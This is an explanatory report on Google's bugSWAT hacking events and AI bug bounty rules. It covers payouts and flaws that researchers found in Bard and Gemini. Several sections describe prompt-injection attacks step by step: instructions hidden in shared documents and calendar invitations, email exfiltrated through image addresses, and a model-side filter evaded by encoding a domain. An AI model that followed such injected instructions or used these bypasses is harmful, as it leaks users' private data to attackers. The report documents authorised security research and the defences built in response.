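# Google's bugSWAT live hacking events for generative AI products

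## How bugSWAT events work and what they have paid

bugSWAT is a series of invitation-only events at which outside security researchers attack Google's products with Google's permission, work beside the company's engineers, and earn money for the flaws they find. Google held two of them in 2024 and four in 2025. The targets have ranged from smartwatches and car software to Google's cloud services. Since the summer of 2023 they have also included products that run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text and write a reply to whatever a user types. The most prominent of these products is Google's chatbot, which launched as Bard in 2023 and which Google renamed Gemini in 2024.

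The events are an offshoot of Google's bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report security flaws privately so that the company can fix them. The money gives someone who discovers how to read strangers' photos, for example, a reason to report the flaw rather than exploit it. Google calls its bounties Vulnerability Reward Programs (VRPs). It started the first in 2010 and now runs separate ones for areas such as Android, the Chrome browser, cloud services and AI. In 2025 they paid a record total of over $17 million to more than 700 researchers, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

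Most bug hunting for Google is done remotely. Anyone can report a flaw in an eligible product at any time, with the steps to reproduce it. Google states that its security engineers review every report. If the flaw is real and new, Google fixes it and pays according to its reward rules. Since June 2023, Google has also announced temporary bonuses for products it wants people to examine. Google's *Bonus Awards Rules* gives the example of a 50% bonus, which adds $500 to a $1,000 reward. But the hunter still works alone, from outside the company, and has to guess how the product works.

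### What changes at a live event

At a live hacking event, the company picks the hunters and the products, sets a deadline, and makes its own engineers available. *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000*, by participant Roni Carta (2024), is the fullest account of how this works at Google and describes the 2023 LLM event. Hunters applied in June for fewer than 20 places. Those who got in could bring one or two top hackers who were in Las Vegas for DEF CON, a hacker conference held there in August. Carta joined this way at the request of a friend, Joseph Thacker, who already had a place. The targets included Bard and the new AI features in the console that customers use to manage Google Cloud.

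The event extended well beyond one day in Las Vegas. Thacker had already been at work for weeks when Google booked a suite at the Venetian hotel for a day during DEF CON, where four hunters sat with the bounty team. Google then moved the deadline to the end of September, which gave hunters time to test a feature launched that month that connected Bard to users' Gmail and Google Drive. Carta and another participant, Justin Gardner, were in Japan at the time. They heard about the launch within half an hour, started attacking the new feature from a hotel lobby, and earned $20,000 for what they found.

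Having engineers in the room is probably the biggest difference from the open programme. Carta's group could describe an idea and have someone check the source code on the spot to see whether it was worth pursuing. An outsider might need days to find that out, or might never manage it. Thacker asked how Google signed certain requests, and Google paid $1,000 for the question after an engineer looked and found that the secret signing key was an ordinary sentence in the code.

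*We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (Carta, 2025) reports that Google gave participants more help in 2024, including a preview of the next Gemini update and detailed documentation of its new features. When one of the attacks by Carta's team worked only some of the time, Google's engineers investigated the internals and established that the most alarming version of it was impossible. Participants in Mexico City in 2025 also saw source code. *Hacking Google with A.I. for $500,000* (brutecat) credits that openness with the researcher's return to Google as a target. The $500,000 came after the event, so an event's own total can leave out some of what it yields.

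Participants can win prizes on top of the normal rewards. In 2023 Google ranked the participants and paid bonuses for the "coolest" bugs. One flaw earned a normal reward of $1,000 and another $5,000 as the coolest of the event. Carta and Gardner won the Most Valuable Hacker award in Las Vegas in 2024, and the 2026 Singapore event had a prize for the best meme. These descriptions come from people who won something and enjoyed themselves, and hunters who earned nothing have less reason to write about the events.

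The invitation list also works as a filter, which is more useful to Google now than in 2023 because AI tools have made it easy to produce bug reports, including bad ones. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reported in October that a flood of AI submissions had led Google to pause its bounty for open-source software. A month later, *Google Cloud raises top bug bounty to USD $250,000* (Sugue, 2026) reported that automation had increased the number of reports reaching the cloud bounty, while the number of valid ones had held steady for 18 months, so Google's engineers are reading more reports to find the same number of bugs. Forty hunters with a track record are unlikely to cause that problem on the same scale, even though some of them, such as brutecat, use AI heavily.

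### Attacks on language models

Carta describes the 2023 event as part of Google's "red teaming". Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses before real attackers do.

Products that contain a language model have all the usual flaws of web software, and hunters at bugSWAT have found plenty of those. They also have a weakness of their own. A language model takes instructions in plain language, and it can't reliably tell the instructions it should follow from other text that happens to be in front of it. Three terms for attacks of this kind come up constantly:

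- **Direct prompt injection:** the user types instructions that make the model act against its developer's rules. For example, an airline's customer tells the support chatbot to forget its refund policy and approve the claim, and the chatbot does.
- **Indirect prompt injection:** the instructions sit in an email, document or web page that the model reads on a victim's behalf and then follows. A stranger sends an email with a line of white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant to send the reader's latest bank statement to a certain address. The victim asks the assistant to summarize the inbox, and the assistant obeys the stranger.
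- **Jailbreak:** a prompt gets a model to produce content that it is meant to refuse. A user who can't get instructions for stealing a car asks for a scene in a novel where an old thief teaches an apprentice, step by step.

People use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" loosely, and a jailbreak that a user types is often a direct prompt injection as well. For a bounty, the more useful distinction is who gets harmed. A user who tricks a model into explaining how to steal a car hasn't attacked anyone's account, whereas someone who hides instructions in white text can use them to steal from a person who only asked for a summary.

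### The record since 2023

Google publishes most of its event totals in its annual bounty reviews. The exception is the October 2023 Tokyo event, whose numbers come from Hupa and Keller (2024), in *Google's ESCAL8 conference*. The Tokyo, Málaga and Mexico City events were all part of ESCAL8, a yearly security conference that Google holds in a different city each time, with a hacking competition and student workshops alongside bugSWAT. A dash means that neither Google nor the participants cited here give a figure.

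| Date | Place | Targets | Hunters | Reports | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 2023 | Las Vegas (August), then remote | LLM products | fewer than 20 places, plus guests | 35 | over $87,000 |
| October 2023 | Tokyo | Vertex AI, Cloud Workstations, Google One VPN, Android Auto, Wear OS | – | 54 | over $100,000 |
| August 2024 | Las Vegas | Gemini, possibly others | 16 | – | $370,000 together with Málaga |
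| October 2024 | Málaga | included cloud products | 40 | – | $370,000 together with Las Vegas |
| April 2025 | Tokyo | AI | – | over 70 | over $400,000 |
| June 2025 | Sunnyvale, California | cloud | – | 130 | $1,600,000 |
| August 2025 | Las Vegas | – | – | 77 | $380,000 |
| October 2025 | Mexico City | AI, Android, cloud and others | 38 | 107 | $566,000 by March 2026 |
| October 2026 | Singapore | included AI and Chrome | – | – | – |

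The four bugSWAT events in 2025 paid about $2.9 million in total, equal to roughly a sixth of all Google's bounty payments that year. More than half of the $2.9 million came from the Sunnyvale event. Google promised several events for 2026. One was in Singapore, where the hunter Monke reported a mix of AI bugs and flaws in code that runs in the user's browser, and won the prize for best Chrome researcher (Monke, 2026, *MonkeHacks #102*).

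It is hard to say how much of this money was for AI bugs. Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building AI applications, was one of five named targets in Tokyo in 2023. In its review of that year, Google reported $70,000 in rewards from live hacking on watches and car software at the same conference. If that is part of the $100,000, which seems likely, AI bugs earned a small share. The Mexico City total also includes rewards for both AI and other products.

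In its review of 2024, Google writes under "Generative AI" that it ran a live hacking event on LLM products, with 35 reports and more than $87,000 in rewards. These figures and the two example write-ups are the same as those for 2023, so anyone who adds up the yearly reviews will count one event twice.

The April 2025 event in Tokyo, described as Google's "first dedicated AI bugSWAT", was at least the second on any ordinary reading. heise repeats the claim in *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*, calling Tokyo the company's first AI security event. But Google itself says the 2023 event targeted LLM products, and Carta calls that event the "LLM bugSWAT" throughout. Perhaps Google means "dedicated" in a narrower sense.

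Mexico City has two different totals, and both were right when they came out. Shortly after the event Arghire, in *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event*, gave the figure in the title. By the time Google (2026) published its review in March, the sum had reached $566,000 "to date", almost a quarter more, for the same 107 reports. Google evidently goes on settling rewards for months, so any total from the week of an event is best read as a minimum. (Arghire's article, on the news site SecurityWeek, also puts the conference in New Mexico, which is a different place.)

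### Dollars per report

Rewards averaged about $2,500 per report at the 2023 LLM event and about $5,700 at Tokyo in 2025. The Tokyo figure is an estimate, since Google gives both the reports and the rewards as "over" a round number. The average was about $4,900 at Las Vegas in 2025, $5,300 at Mexico City and $12,300 at Sunnyvale. These averages don't show that Google's AI products became less secure between 2023 and 2025, or that its cloud is less secure than its AI.

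Google sets the rewards. Its top cloud reward was $151,515 from 2024, while the AI bounty that opened in October 2025 offered up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data. In November 2026 Google raised the cloud maximum again, to $250,000, for taking full control of arbitrary customers' projects. Rewards also fall, and SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that some for Chrome had dropped by 90%. If hunters brought identical Chrome bugs of that kind to an event before and after the cut, the average payout would fall by the same percentage even if the browser had not changed.

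With so few reports, a handful of people can also shift the average considerably. Carta, Thacker and Gardner together made $50,000 in 2023, well over half of the event's total payout, and one of their reports earned almost a quarter of that total. Prize money probably makes the average even harder to interpret, if Google counts the bonuses in its totals.

It isn't clear what counts as a report. Google writes that hunters "filed" more than 70 in Tokyo, while heise calls them 70 valid reports, which is a stricter standard. The standard used can greatly affect the average payout per report. In 2025, Google's cloud bounty program as a whole processed 1,774 reports and paid over $3.5 million, according to SecurityWeek. That is about $2,000 per report, a sixth of the average for Google's cloud services at the Sunnyvale event that year. The most likely explanation is that the yearly count includes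 every submission, good or bad, while the 130 Sunnyvale reports came from hunters Google had picked.

Report counts alone are also hard to interpret. Android submissions fell by 8% in 2024 while serious flaws rose by 2%, and Google took this as evidence that Android had become harder to break. In Tokyo, a high number of reports was considered good news. Either interpretation may be correct, but the counts can't confirm it. To judge whether Gemini is getting more secure, one would want to know how many hours skilled people need to find a serious flaw now compared with a year ago, but the event totals don't include hours.

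## What researchers found in Bard and Gemini

Roni Carta's two write-ups describe five flaws from the Las Vegas events of 2023 and 2024 in enough detail to follow. Four were ordinary kinds of software mistakes that existed long before chatbots. The fifth allowed someone's email to be copied out of Bard. It depended on how a language model treats the text it reads, and it earned the largest reward Carta mentions.

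### Other people's pictures

Joseph Thacker had already found a flaw in Bard by the time Carta joined him in August 2023. He probably found it in mid-July, judging by a date stamp in the request he documented. Bard had recently become able to describe pictures. When a user uploaded one, Google's server stored it and gave it a file path. The browser then sent that path along with the user's question, and Bard described whatever picture was stored there.

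Thacker tested this with two accounts and a proxy, a tool that lets a hunter read and edit the traffic between a browser and a server. He uploaded a picture from one account and copied its label. Then he uploaded a different picture from the other account and replaced its label with the copied one before sending the request. Bard described the first account's picture because the server never checked whether the requester owned the file. Security researchers call this flaw, one of the most common in web software, an insecure direct object reference.

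Bard could also read text in images, so an attacker might have obtained the contents of a photographed letter or a screenshot of company accounts. The attacker would have needed some way to learn or guess the label, which ended in a long string of random-looking characters. Thacker knew it only because he controlled both accounts. Carta's claim that this applied to any picture the victim had uploaded is therefore probably a little too strong.

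Carta does not report a reward for this flaw. Bard correctly described the image that the server had given it, so the flaw was not in the model, and a better model would have leaked the image in more detail.

### Two flaws in the Google Cloud console

Carta looked at a Google Cloud console interface that used GraphQL, a language that lets a web page specify exactly which data it needs from a server. An attacker who can edit the query can use that flexibility to try requests the page would never make.

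Google had guarded against this by signing its queries. A signature is a short code that Google computes from the query's text with a secret key. If anyone changes the query, the code no longer matches and the server rejects the query. Google computed the signatures in advance and put them in the web page, so the key never reached the browser. Carta tried editing a query and got an error.

But each signature sat inside the query it protected. A signature can't cover itself, so Google's check left signatures out when it compared the text with the code. Carta and Thacker could therefore paste in extra copies of a valid signature without invalidating the query, and the server apparently checked every copy. It took 0.9 seconds to respond with 10 copies and almost 12 seconds with 100,000. Overloading a live service can knock it offline for everyone, so they asked Google's team for permission before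 demonstrating the full effect. With a million copies, a single request took 109 seconds.

An attacker could have sent thousands of these requests a minute to tie up part of Google's servers. Carta doubted this would bring Google down, and expected its systems to add capacity automatically while engineers dealt with the attack. That may be why the normal reward was only $1,000, although the flaw also won the $5,000 bonus for the coolest bug.

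The signatures also led to Thacker's $1,000 question about how Google signed its requests. If the hunters could forge a signature, they could get an edited query past the check that had stopped Carta. Google's signing key was an ordinary sentence in the source code. Signing keys should be long and random, and developers normally keep them out of the code, where too many people can see them.

The engineers argued in front of the hunters about whether to pay. Some said no outsider could exploit the flaw because the sentence was too hard to guess. Others replied that nobody would have noticed the problem without Thacker's question. The engineers never told the hunters the sentence, but they spent a few hours working it into their conversation as a joke.

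Even with the key, an attacker would probably have needed a second flaw to reach other customers' data. The signature only showed that Google had written the query, and a server normally checks separately what each user is allowed to see.

Neither flaw involved a language model. The interface that Carta overloaded handled billing accounts, and the hunters were looking at it only because the same console had new AI features. So Google paid at least $7,000 for such flaws through its event on LLM products.

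### An email in the address of a picture

The email flaw depended on Bard Extensions, a feature released in September that let Bard search a user's Gmail, Drive and Docs. If Google had kept to the original deadline, the event would not have included its best-documented attack on a language model.

Carta started with the way Bard displayed its answers. Bard could write in Markdown, a simple notation for links, headings and images, and the web page displayed the formatted result. Browsers load images automatically, whereas a malicious link works only if the victim clicks on it. An image's address can include extra text, which the owner of the server at that address can read. Carta's idea was to have Bard read an email and write its contents into the address of an image.

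The browser blocked Carta's first attempt. Google's page had a content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load images and other material. His test server wasn't on the list, so the browser never contacted it.

Justin Gardner then read the list more closely and found that it allowed images from any address under a domain that Google also uses for servers it rents to cloud customers. Anyone can rent one, so Gardner quickly became a Google Cloud customer to get past the restriction.

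Bard itself then said it couldn't help with any request that mentioned the rented server's domain, so the two suspected a filter. They got around it by using a forwarding service on Google's main website, which the policy also allowed, to send the browser on to their server. They also encoded part of the server's name, which a browser would still read as the same name but the filter didn't recognize.

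After that the whole chain worked. Bard opened the most recent email in the inbox and copied out the text, replacing the spaces with plus signs so that it would fit in a web address. It then wrote an image with the email at the end of the address. The page displayed the image, the browser requested it, and Gardner's server received the email. Google paid $20,000, plus $1,337 for the third-coolest bug of the event. (The odd number is an old hacker joke: the digits look like "leet", short for "elite".)

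Carta, Thacker and Gardner took the top three places in 2023 and earned $50,000 between them. The rewards Carta lists for that year add up to $28,337, so the remaining $21,663 must have come from the picture flaw, other prizes, or bugs he doesn't describe.

The attack as he describes it still had a gap, because the instructions to Bard were in a prompt that the user typed. A thief who could type into the victim's Bard account would have little need for the image trick.

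### How a shared document delivers the instructions

Thacker had also been working with two other researchers, Johann Rehberger and Kai Greshake, and their version filled this gap. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, Rehberger describes asking Bard to summarize some of his old YouTube videos, which contained instructions for language models. Bard followed the instructions. He then got the same result with a Google Doc. Documents are more worrying because an attacker can share one with a person who never asked for it, and the instructions take effect when the victim's use of Bard brings it up.

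Rehberger disguised his document as a legal department's notice, with steps that every reader had to follow. The steps instructed Bard to put the first 20 words of the user's conversation in the address of an image. He had to include several worked examples to make Bard do this properly, which his earlier attacks on other chatbots hadn't required, and he succeeded on the tenth try.

Rehberger also had to get past the browser's list of permitted sites, and he did so differently from Gardner. Google Apps Script lets anyone write small programs that run on Google's own domains, which the list allowed. He wrote one that saved the text stolen from Bard to a Google Doc, where the attacker could read it.

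Rehberger stole part of a conversation, whereas Carta and Gardner stole an email. Neither write-up demonstrates using a stranger's document to steal an email. But both halves of that attack worked in the same product in the same month, and an attacker could very likely have combined them. Google credits both findings to the 2023 event. Carta writes that the two groups reached the same idea without discussing it, although Thacker was in one group and had told the other about the launch.

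Rehberger reported the flaw on 19 September 2023. He asked for an update a month later because he wanted to show the attack at a conference, and Google confirmed that it had fixed the problem. The list of permitted sites hadn't changed and Bard still displayed images, so Embrace The Red suggests that Google had started filtering out attempts to put data in image addresses.

Both the model and the software around it were at fault. The software displayed images from addresses that the model had written, and its list of permitted sites was too broad. Google could fix those problems with ordinary engineering. The model also followed instructions in a stranger's document, which is much harder to fix. Simon Willison (2023), a developer who writes about language models, commented that attacks like Rehberger's are inevitable when a system has access to private data and also reads text from untrusted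 sources.

According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Gemini no longer displays images from external addresses, which blocks the method that Carta and Rehberger used. Google also trained Gemini on examples of attacks, added separate models that scan emails and files for malicious instructions, and made Gemini ask the user before taking risky actions such as deleting calendar events.

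*Gemini Browsing Tool*, a 2025 report by the security company Tenable, describes how attackers could still extract data after Google had restricted images and links. Gemini could open web pages for the user, and a malicious prompt could make it visit an address that contained the user's location and saved personal information, which sent both to the website's owner. Carta's attack worked the same way, except that the victim's browser sent the data by loading an image. Google has fixed this flaw too, but writes in a later post that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on."

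### Inside Gemini's code sandbox

At the 2024 event, Carta and Gardner spent much of their time on a feature that let Gemini write and run Python programs. Because running strangers' code is dangerous, Google ran it in a sandbox, a sealed environment that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Google offered $100,000 to anyone who could break out. Carta and Gardner didn't manage it, and Carta knew of nobody who had. Someone on Google's security team had suggested the more promising approach of looking for anything inside the sandbox that shouldn't be there.

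Users could edit the code Gemini wrote before running it, so Gardner and Carta replaced it with code that listed the files in the sandbox. One was a 579 MB program. The sandbox had no internet connection, so they could copy the program only by printing it on the screen as text. Because printing all of it at once made the sandbox hang, they printed it in pieces of about 10 MB, using a tool to automate the requests, and reassembled the file on their own computer.

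The file contained Google source code, including code that connected Gemini to services such as Google Flights. It also contained a string for detecting attempts to copy the code. Carta's write-up takes its title from this leak, which was less serious than it appeared because Google's security team had reviewed the source code before launch and approved it for public exposure.

The next day, the researchers found that the program also contained internal data definitions, files that set out how Google's systems structure the information they exchange. One listed the categories Google uses to classify user data, and others dealt with login credentials and permissions. Google treats these definitions as highly confidential, and its reviewers had not meant to release them. An automated step in the build process, which turns source code into a finished program, had added them. That step adds security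 definitions whenever it detects that a program might need them, but this program did not need them.

The definitions contained no user data or passwords. They could have helped someone plan an attack, but they wouldn't have given access to anything protected. Carta doesn't report how much Google paid for the finding, but the finding helped him and Gardner win the event's top award. The fault lay entirely in the build process, and Gemini did little more than provide the button that ran the code.

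Carta and Gardner tried one attack that went through the model. Code that a user ran by pressing the button had no access to Google's other services, but code that Gemini ran on its own, for example to look up a flight, used a sandbox that could call them. Gemini made a plan before writing this kind of code, so Carta and Gardner tried to insert instructions at the planning stage that would get their own code into that sandbox. This sometimes seemed to work. They hoped to go on to read files on Google's internal systems, but Google's engineers ruled that out because the necessary function couldn't be called from inside the sandbox.

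### Less to read since 2025

The 2025 events paid far more than the 2023 event, but their participants seem to have published much less about the AI flaws they found. The Tokyo winners discussed theirs on a podcast, in Critical Thinking's *We Won Google's AI Hacking Event in Tokyo* (2025), which has more than an hour of debriefing and technical lessons. The guests included Carta and Ciarán Cotter, known as Monke. That October, Cotter and another hunter, Vitor Falcão, discussed their success in Mexico City in Critical Thinking's *Google’s Top AI Hackers* (2025). Neither event appears to have led to a written account of an attack on Gemini as detailed as Carta's.

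The most substantial write-up to come out of the Mexico City event describes how brutecat used AI to attack Google's APIs, rather than attacking an AI product. APIs are the interfaces through which programs request data and services from one another. The project covered 1,500 APIs and 3,600 of the keys that programs use to identify themselves to APIs. TechRepublic's *Google Bug Hunter Claims $500K From AI-Assisted Vulnerability Pipeline* reports that the keys came from more than 60,000 Android app files and that Google hadn't confirmed the $500,000 total.

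Well-documented attacks on Gemini from 2025 are found only outside the events. In one, described in *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) hid instructions for Gemini in calendar invitations, which, like shared documents, a stranger can send to anyone. They reported the attack through Google's ordinary bounty on 22 February 2025, about two months before the Tokyo event. Google's response, printed in the paper's appendix, describes new defences against indirect prompt injection and tests that reran the original attacks along with many variations. Rehberger had reported the same weakness 17 months before Nassi and colleagues did, using a shared document instead of an invitation.

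## How Google decided which AI bugs to pay for

When bug hunters attacked Bard in the summer of 2023, Google had not yet published any rules about which AI bugs it would pay for. It published the first set on 26 October, about four weeks after the event's final deadline (Google, 2023). Google added the rules to the Abuse VRP, its bounty program for harmful misuse of product features, and sorted attacks on AI into five kinds by technique.

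| Kind of attack | Google would pay for | Google would not pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | injections the victim can't see that change the victim's account or property; injections into tools whose answers decide something that directly affects victims; extraction of a preamble that contains sensitive information | jailbreaks, and false or offensive answers in the user's own session; extraction of a harmless preamble |
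| Training data extraction | recovery of sensitive, non-public items | recovery of public or harmless items |
| Manipulating models | backdoors and poisoned training data, if the model's output then changes a victim's account or data | the same attacks without that effect |
| Adversarial perturbation | inputs that reliably fool a security control in a way an attacker could exploit | wrong answers with no plausible route to harm |
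| Model theft | the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | inexact copies; models that aren't confidential |

A preamble is the text a developer gives a model before the user's first message to tell it how to behave. Bug hunters like to extract preambles, but most contain nothing secret. Google would pay only if the text contained something sensitive, such as a password.

Training data extraction works because models memorize some of what they are trained on. A prompt that made Bard recite a private person's phone number would qualify, but not one that made it recite the opening of a famous novel. Google's table mistakenly gives "membership inference" as another name for this. That term normally means determining whether a particular record was in the training data, without necessarily recovering it.

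Manipulating a model changes how it behaves later. An attacker might plant text in the training data so that an email assistant deletes a user's messages whenever it reads a certain phrase. That phrase is a backdoor. Adversarial perturbation alters the input instead of the model, often so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Google would pay for a few changed bytes that make a malware scanner pass an infected file, but not for a photo of a cat that a model misclassifies as a toaster. The weights in the last row are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who has them and the architecture can run a copy.

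Beyond the five categories, Google also covered any other flaw in an AI tool that clearly met its usual standard for a security or abuse issue. It excluded bugs it already knew about, possible copyright violations, and harmful uses of AI that other tools already allow. For example, Google won't pay for a report that its chatbot can find a weakness in an open-source program if a free scanner can find it too.

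### Who has to be harmed

Most of these rules follow from the principle that Google pays when an attacker can harm someone else, but not when a user gets bad output in their own session. The victim is usually a user with an account, but model theft harms Google, and training data extraction harms people who may never have used a Google product.

Google directs complaints about bad output to a feedback channel inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that this feedback records the model version and the user's context, which Google's AI safety teams need to diagnose the problem, and that the lasting fix is to train the model further. Not everyone accepts that this justifies excluding jailbreaks from a bounty.

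### The link to the 2023 event is weak

The Las Vegas event may have led to the October rules, but this is an inference. The timing fits, and *Vulnerability Reward Program* (2024), Google's review of 2023, describes the event in one paragraph and the rules in the next.

Google credits sources other than bugSWAT for the new rules. It presented them as part of carrying out the voluntary AI commitments that it and other companies had made at the White House in July 2023. It said the table drew on exercises by its AI Red Team, an internal group that attacks Google's own AI systems. The October announcement doesn't mention bugSWAT. The review of 2023 does, but it again attributes the rules to the White House commitments.

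The table itself is also evidence against a strong link to the event. The event's highest-paid known bug let an attacker copy a victim's email out of Bard. None of the five categories clearly covers that, because the prompt attacks Google listed either change something that belongs to the victim or influence a decision. Google could still pay for a stolen email under the catch-all, but if it had written the table around the event, it would probably have included a line about stealing users' data.

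The engineers who handled the event's reports may well have influenced the rules, but nothing Google has published confirms it, and the commitments and the AI Red Team are enough to explain why the rules appeared. Google has also never published a breakdown of the event's 35 reports. The table lists the kinds of attack Google would pay for in future, so readers can't use it to work out what the hunters found in Las Vegas.

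### What an AI bug could earn before October 2025

Some of these attacks were an odd fit for the Abuse VRP. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can do unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. For example, a social app might let people check which of their contacts have joined, and a spammer could use that feature to look up millions of numbers. Google wouldn't remove a feature like that, but it might limit the number of lookups.

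As the rules stood in March 2025, the reward depended on how much damage an attack could do and how likely it was to work.

| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| **Medium probability** | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| **Low probability** | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | public credit, no money |

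Impact covered privacy violations, financial loss and other harm, as well as the number of users at risk. Probability fell if the victim was likely to notice, or if the attacker first needed something hard to get, such as access to the victim's device. Google gives the example of an attacker who has to guess a victim's ID. The flaw that exposed other people's pictures in Bard similarly required the attacker to have a long, random-looking label. On this grid, a high-impact attack that Google considered unlikely to work would have earned $1,337.

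The judges could pay more than the grid amount for an unusually clever or severe AI bug, and Google had a separate reward table for ordinary security flaws, with much higher top rewards. So a hunter who had tricked Gemini into leaking data might not know which table Google would use. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google security engineering managers Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett as admitting that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" and that people were confused about how Google handled AI abuse.

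### The AI VRP sorts bugs by harm

Google launched the AI VRP in October 2025 with a single set of rules for AI bugs. One panel now reviews each report and pays the highest reward that either the abuse or the security rules allow. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google developed the programme from feedback from researchers who had taken part in the Abuse VRP. This is a clearer link between bug hunters and the rules than anything Google has published about 2023, although the article doesn't single out bugSWAT participants.

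The biggest change is that Google now sorts bugs by their effect on the victim, rather than by attack technique as it did in 2023. A malicious document and a malicious calendar invitation belong in the same category if both cause the victim's files to be deleted.

Google sorts AI bugs into eight categories. The most serious is a rogue action, an attack that changes a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact", as TechRadar quotes Google. Theft of sensitive data ranks second. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the lesser harms, including stealing a model's parameters, planting a convincing phishing page on a Google site, and persistently manipulating another user's AI environment. Hunters can also report ways to use features without authorization or persistently block other people from a service.

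The reward also depends on the product:

- **Flagship products** are the AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail and Drive. A rogue action here earns up to $20,000 and data theft up to $15,000.
- **Standard products** include Jules, AI Studio and the less central Workspace applications. Rogue actions and data theft both earn up to $15,000.
- **Other products** are most of the remaining places where Google has built in AI. Data theft earns up to $10,000.

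Google pays up to $5,000 for bugs that enable phishing or model theft, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. That seems low for model theft, since a copy of Gemini's weights would be worth far more to a competitor, though Google presumably doesn't expect to match what a competitor would pay.

These are base rewards. Google can add up to 50% for a novel bug or an excellent report, so a $20,000 reward for a rogue action can reach $30,000. The top reward in the old abuse grid was $13,337, so the top base reward is now 50% higher and the maximum with bonuses is more than double. This comparison somewhat overstates the increase, because Google could already pay more than the abuse grid allowed for an AI bug that it treated as an ordinary security flaw.

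### Google does pay for some prompt injections

Press coverage of the launch often misstated, or at least oversimplified, one rule. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were outside the new programme, which might lead a hunter who read only that coverage not to report a bug worth $20,000.

Google excludes direct prompt injection, but indirect prompt injection that harms a victim is one of the main kinds of bug the programme is meant to find. OODA Loop, a technology news site, relays two of Google's examples. In one, a hidden prompt makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, an injection makes the model summarize all of a victim's email and send the summary to the attacker.

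### Five event findings under both sets of rules

Google hasn't said how it would classify the five flaws that Carta described from the 2023 and 2024 events, so the entries below are an interpretation of its rules. They depend largely on how the 2025 rules define an AI issue. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a bug qualifies only if interaction with a language model or other generative AI is an integral part of it.

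| Finding | What Google paid | October 2023 rules | October 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's pictures in Bard | not reported | catch-all | probably data theft, up to $15,000 |
| Overloading the cloud console | $1,000, plus a $5,000 prize | ordinary security flaw | outside the AI VRP |
| Guessable signing key | $1,000 | ordinary security flaw, if it qualified | outside the AI VRP |
| Email copied out of Bard | $20,000, plus a $1,337 prize | catch-all | data theft, up to $15,000 |
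| Internal definitions in Gemini's sandbox | not reported | catch-all | probably outside the AI VRP |

None of the five fits neatly into a category Google named in 2023. The sandbox finding comes close to model theft, but that category covered only a model's architecture and weights, and Carta and Gardner recovered source code and data definitions. The finding probably falls outside the 2025 definition as well, since they got the files by running their own code and didn't have to manipulate Gemini's behavior.

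The picture flaw is harder to classify, and Google could decide either way. The server's missing ownership check has nothing to do with AI, but the attacker learned what the picture showed only from Bard's description, so the model was arguably integral to the theft.

Researchers can still earn money for bugs outside the AI VRP through Google's other bounties. In principle, the general bounty covers any Google web service that handles reasonably sensitive user data. Flaws in the cloud console would now probably go to the separate cloud bounty.

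The reward for the email flaw is the easiest to estimate. The flaw is data theft from a flagship product, and it is nearly identical to Google's own example of an injection that sends off a summary of someone's email. It isn't a rogue action, because it doesn't change the victim's inbox. The base reward would be at most $15,000, a quarter less than Google paid in 2023, and the full 50% bonus would raise that to $22,500.

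That price is for attacks in which the attacker can deliver the instructions to a victim. Carta and Gardner typed theirs into Bard themselves. Google paid them even though, under a strict reading of either set of rules, a user who extracts their own email hasn't harmed anyone. A hunter today would do better to put the instructions in a shared document, as Rehberger did, before reporting the bug.

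The table also shows that a live event can pay a hunter more than the open programme. Google offered $100,000 at the 2024 event for breaking out of Gemini's sandbox, five times the AI VRP's highest base reward.

### What the AI bounties have paid

In its review of 2024, Google reported that the first year of AI bounties brought in over 150 reports and paid over $55,000 in rewards, and that one report in six led to "key improvements". That is about $370 per report, compared with $2,500 at the 2023 event. The real gap is probably smaller, since the 150 seem to include reports that earned nothing. If Google paid only for the 25 or so that led to improvements, the average was about $2,200.

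The first year's $55,000 can't include the 2023 event, which alone paid more than that. Later totals are harder to reconcile. When Google launched the AI VRP in October 2025, Kotsovinos and Flynn put its rewards for AI issues so far at over $430,000. But the Tokyo event in April 2025 paid over $400,000, which comes to more than $455,000 with the first year's $55,000 and more than $540,000 with the 2023 event as well.

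There are at least two plausible explanations. Google may not have finished paying for the Tokyo bugs by October, since it keeps settling rewards long after an event, as it did with Mexico City. It may also have counted some of the Tokyo bugs as ordinary security flaws, as it could with most of the five in the table above.

Sources also disagree about how much of the 2025 total came through the AI VRP. heise reports that Google paid $890,000 for AI vulnerabilities that year, including $390,000 through the AI VRP after it launched in October. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives the same total but puts the AI VRP's share at $350,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes the whole $890,000 to the AI VRP, which is probably a simplification because the programme ran for less than three months of the year.

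Subtracting the AI VRP's share leaves $500,000 or $540,000 for the rest of 2025. Both are more than the $430,000 Google had reported for all its AI rewards up to that October. So either the two totals must cover different things, or Google later added a good deal of money to the earlier months. The short version of its 2025 review gives no yearly AI total, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

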